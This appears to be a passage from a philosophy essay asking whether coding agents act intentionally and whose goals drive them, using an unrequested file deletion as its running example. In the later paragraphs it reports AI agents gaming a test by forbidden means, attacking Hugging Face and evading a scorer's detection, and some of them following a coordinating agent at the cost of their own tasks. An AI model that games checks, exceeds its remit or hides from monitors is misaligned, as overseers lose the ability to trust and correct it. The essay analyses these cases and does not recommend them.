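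If the agent deleted the file in only 50 of the 100 runs and nothing but a random choice made the difference, Keshet's argument would be stronger. Even then, what the agent does after the random choice matters. If someone who can't decide between holidays in Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach tosses a coin and then books a hotel in Daytona Beach, she still books it on purpose. An agent that deletes the file after a random choice and then corrects every reference to it in the program is in a similar position, but an agent that carries on as though the file were still there is not.

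Keshet also considers whether a language model might respond to reasons in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, and says that statistical correlations rather than reasons govern its behaviour. But "statistical" describes how the model learned and how it picks words, which doesn't settle what its outputs respond to. Nanda's network also learned from examples, and it ended up with a method for adding. Keshet describes training as predicting the next word in existing text, but, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, developers also train models on how people or other models rate their responses. Because of this further training, we can't infer that models don't respond to reasons from the fact that they first learned to predict text, though the further training doesn't show that they do.

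He may still be right about responsibility. He points out that a model may produce an argument that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without treating either view as binding. But the cases of Phil and the spider showed that intentional activity requires much less than a settled view.

### Whose mechanism it is

Even if a coding agent's output belongs to the working of the right kind of mechanism, the mechanism might not be the agent's own. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that AI systems may have minimal agency, which requires only that a system be distinct from its surroundings and do something there by itself, according to some goal or norm. But she argues that the goals belong to the people who designed and approved the system. In her example, software that monitors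 people's mental health overestimates the risk of self-harm when the information is unclear. To explain this fully, we have to mention that its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, as well as how the software works. A system may set itself smaller goals, but these serve the ones it was given.

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that every AI system meets the conditions for minimal agency. He considers the goal requirement trivial because developers program every system to reduce errors, gain rewards or carry out some function. He therefore proposes a scale of agency from minimal agency to Davidson's theory. A scale suits Stout's problem with thermostats, which differ from people only in degree. However, Longin's conditions require the system to generate its own norms, and it is far from obvious that a program does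 this when its developers chose what it counts as an error. Popa's question about whose goals they are is the right one here.

Her answer still leaves open whose mechanism is at work. An assistant who books a flight for her employer gets the goal from him, but she does the booking, and if the first airline has no seats she tries another. The cases of Plum and Ann suggested that where someone's ends come from matters less than whether another agent is using the mechanism for his own ends. The user is using the coding agent for his own ends, but unlike Ann, who selects each of Tom's movements, he only describes what he wants done. He may not know that settings.old exists. The deletion belongs to a mechanism that determined what the task required, which the user had not done, and this is a reason to attribute the deletion to the agent.

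The comparison with the assistant is limited because she also has ends apart from her employer's. She wants to be paid, and she might refuse to book the flight. A coding agent that does exactly what its user wants is more like the faithful helper, or even a prosthetic arm, and we learn little from such behaviour about whether it has ends of its own. We would learn more from behaviour that serves neither the user nor the developer. OpenAI's agents pursued a passing score by means their instructions ruled out, and METR found that they recognised the attack was outside their tasks. Popa could reply that OpenAI had set the goal of passing and designed the test badly. She says something similar about a toy robot that injures a child while running around to entertain the child. That reply gives a good reason to hold the developers responsible, but it does not show that they were doing what the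 agents did.

A Kantian would object more generally that no machine has ends. Kant distinguished organisms, which organise and maintain themselves, from mechanisms such as watches, whose purpose comes from outside. On this view, a watch can malfunction, but it can't deliberately do something it shouldn't. The Kantian can turn this into a test, on which a system acts only if we can distinguish cases where it malfunctions from cases where it works perfectly well and deliberately does something it shouldn't. Speaking is a kind of action, so a language model that fails the test produces text that people can use but does not speak.

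The test is useful, and it gives a plausible verdict on the early deletion, where the system malfunctioned because it had lost the user's request. It is less clear that today's systems always fail the test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not lost their instructions, and they adapted what they did to avoid detection by a scorer. The Kantian can answer that this goal still came from outside, because training put it into them. But that answer relies on the requirement that an agent maintain itself, which seems to be separate from whether it acts intentionally. A bacterium maintains itself without doing anything intentionally. A man who no longer cares whether he lives can still post a letter intentionally, and his act is intentional because he would walk to another box if the first one were sealed. A Kantian would point out that he is still an organism, but it is hard to see how his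 body's self-maintenance helps make the act intentional.

It is also unclear what counts as the system. Frankish notes that it might be a model running on a particular server, or something that exists only during a single session. A coding agent also relies on software that stores the conversation and runs the commands. If we count this software as part of the agent, the agent forgot the user's request. If we count only the model, losing the request was more like having someone else take a note off your desk. Either way, the agent did not disobey the user on purpose.

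The boundary matters more if the software itself deletes the file. Suppose the agent's long plan fills the disk, and the software automatically deletes the oldest file, settings.old, to make room. This case is the closest counterpart to the climber's, because the plan to delete the file causes its deletion only by taking up space. If the software is separate from the agent, the deletion belongs to another mechanism, as the drying of the washing belonged to the tumble dryer. If the software is part of the agent, the deletion resembles the dilation of a person's pupils, which happens in her but is not something she does. The mechanism would have deleted the oldest file whatever the new version needed.

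The question is harder when agents work together. METR traced 30 randomly chosen agents from the Hugging Face incident and found that nine had received assignments that came, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinating agent. Some agents took on experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. If an agent did this because it had adopted the group's goal, and would have found another way to help if the experiment had been impossible, it resembles the assistant who books the flight. If it would have carried out any assignment, helpful or not, the process looks more like the coordinator's. The agents could exchange the same messages in either case.
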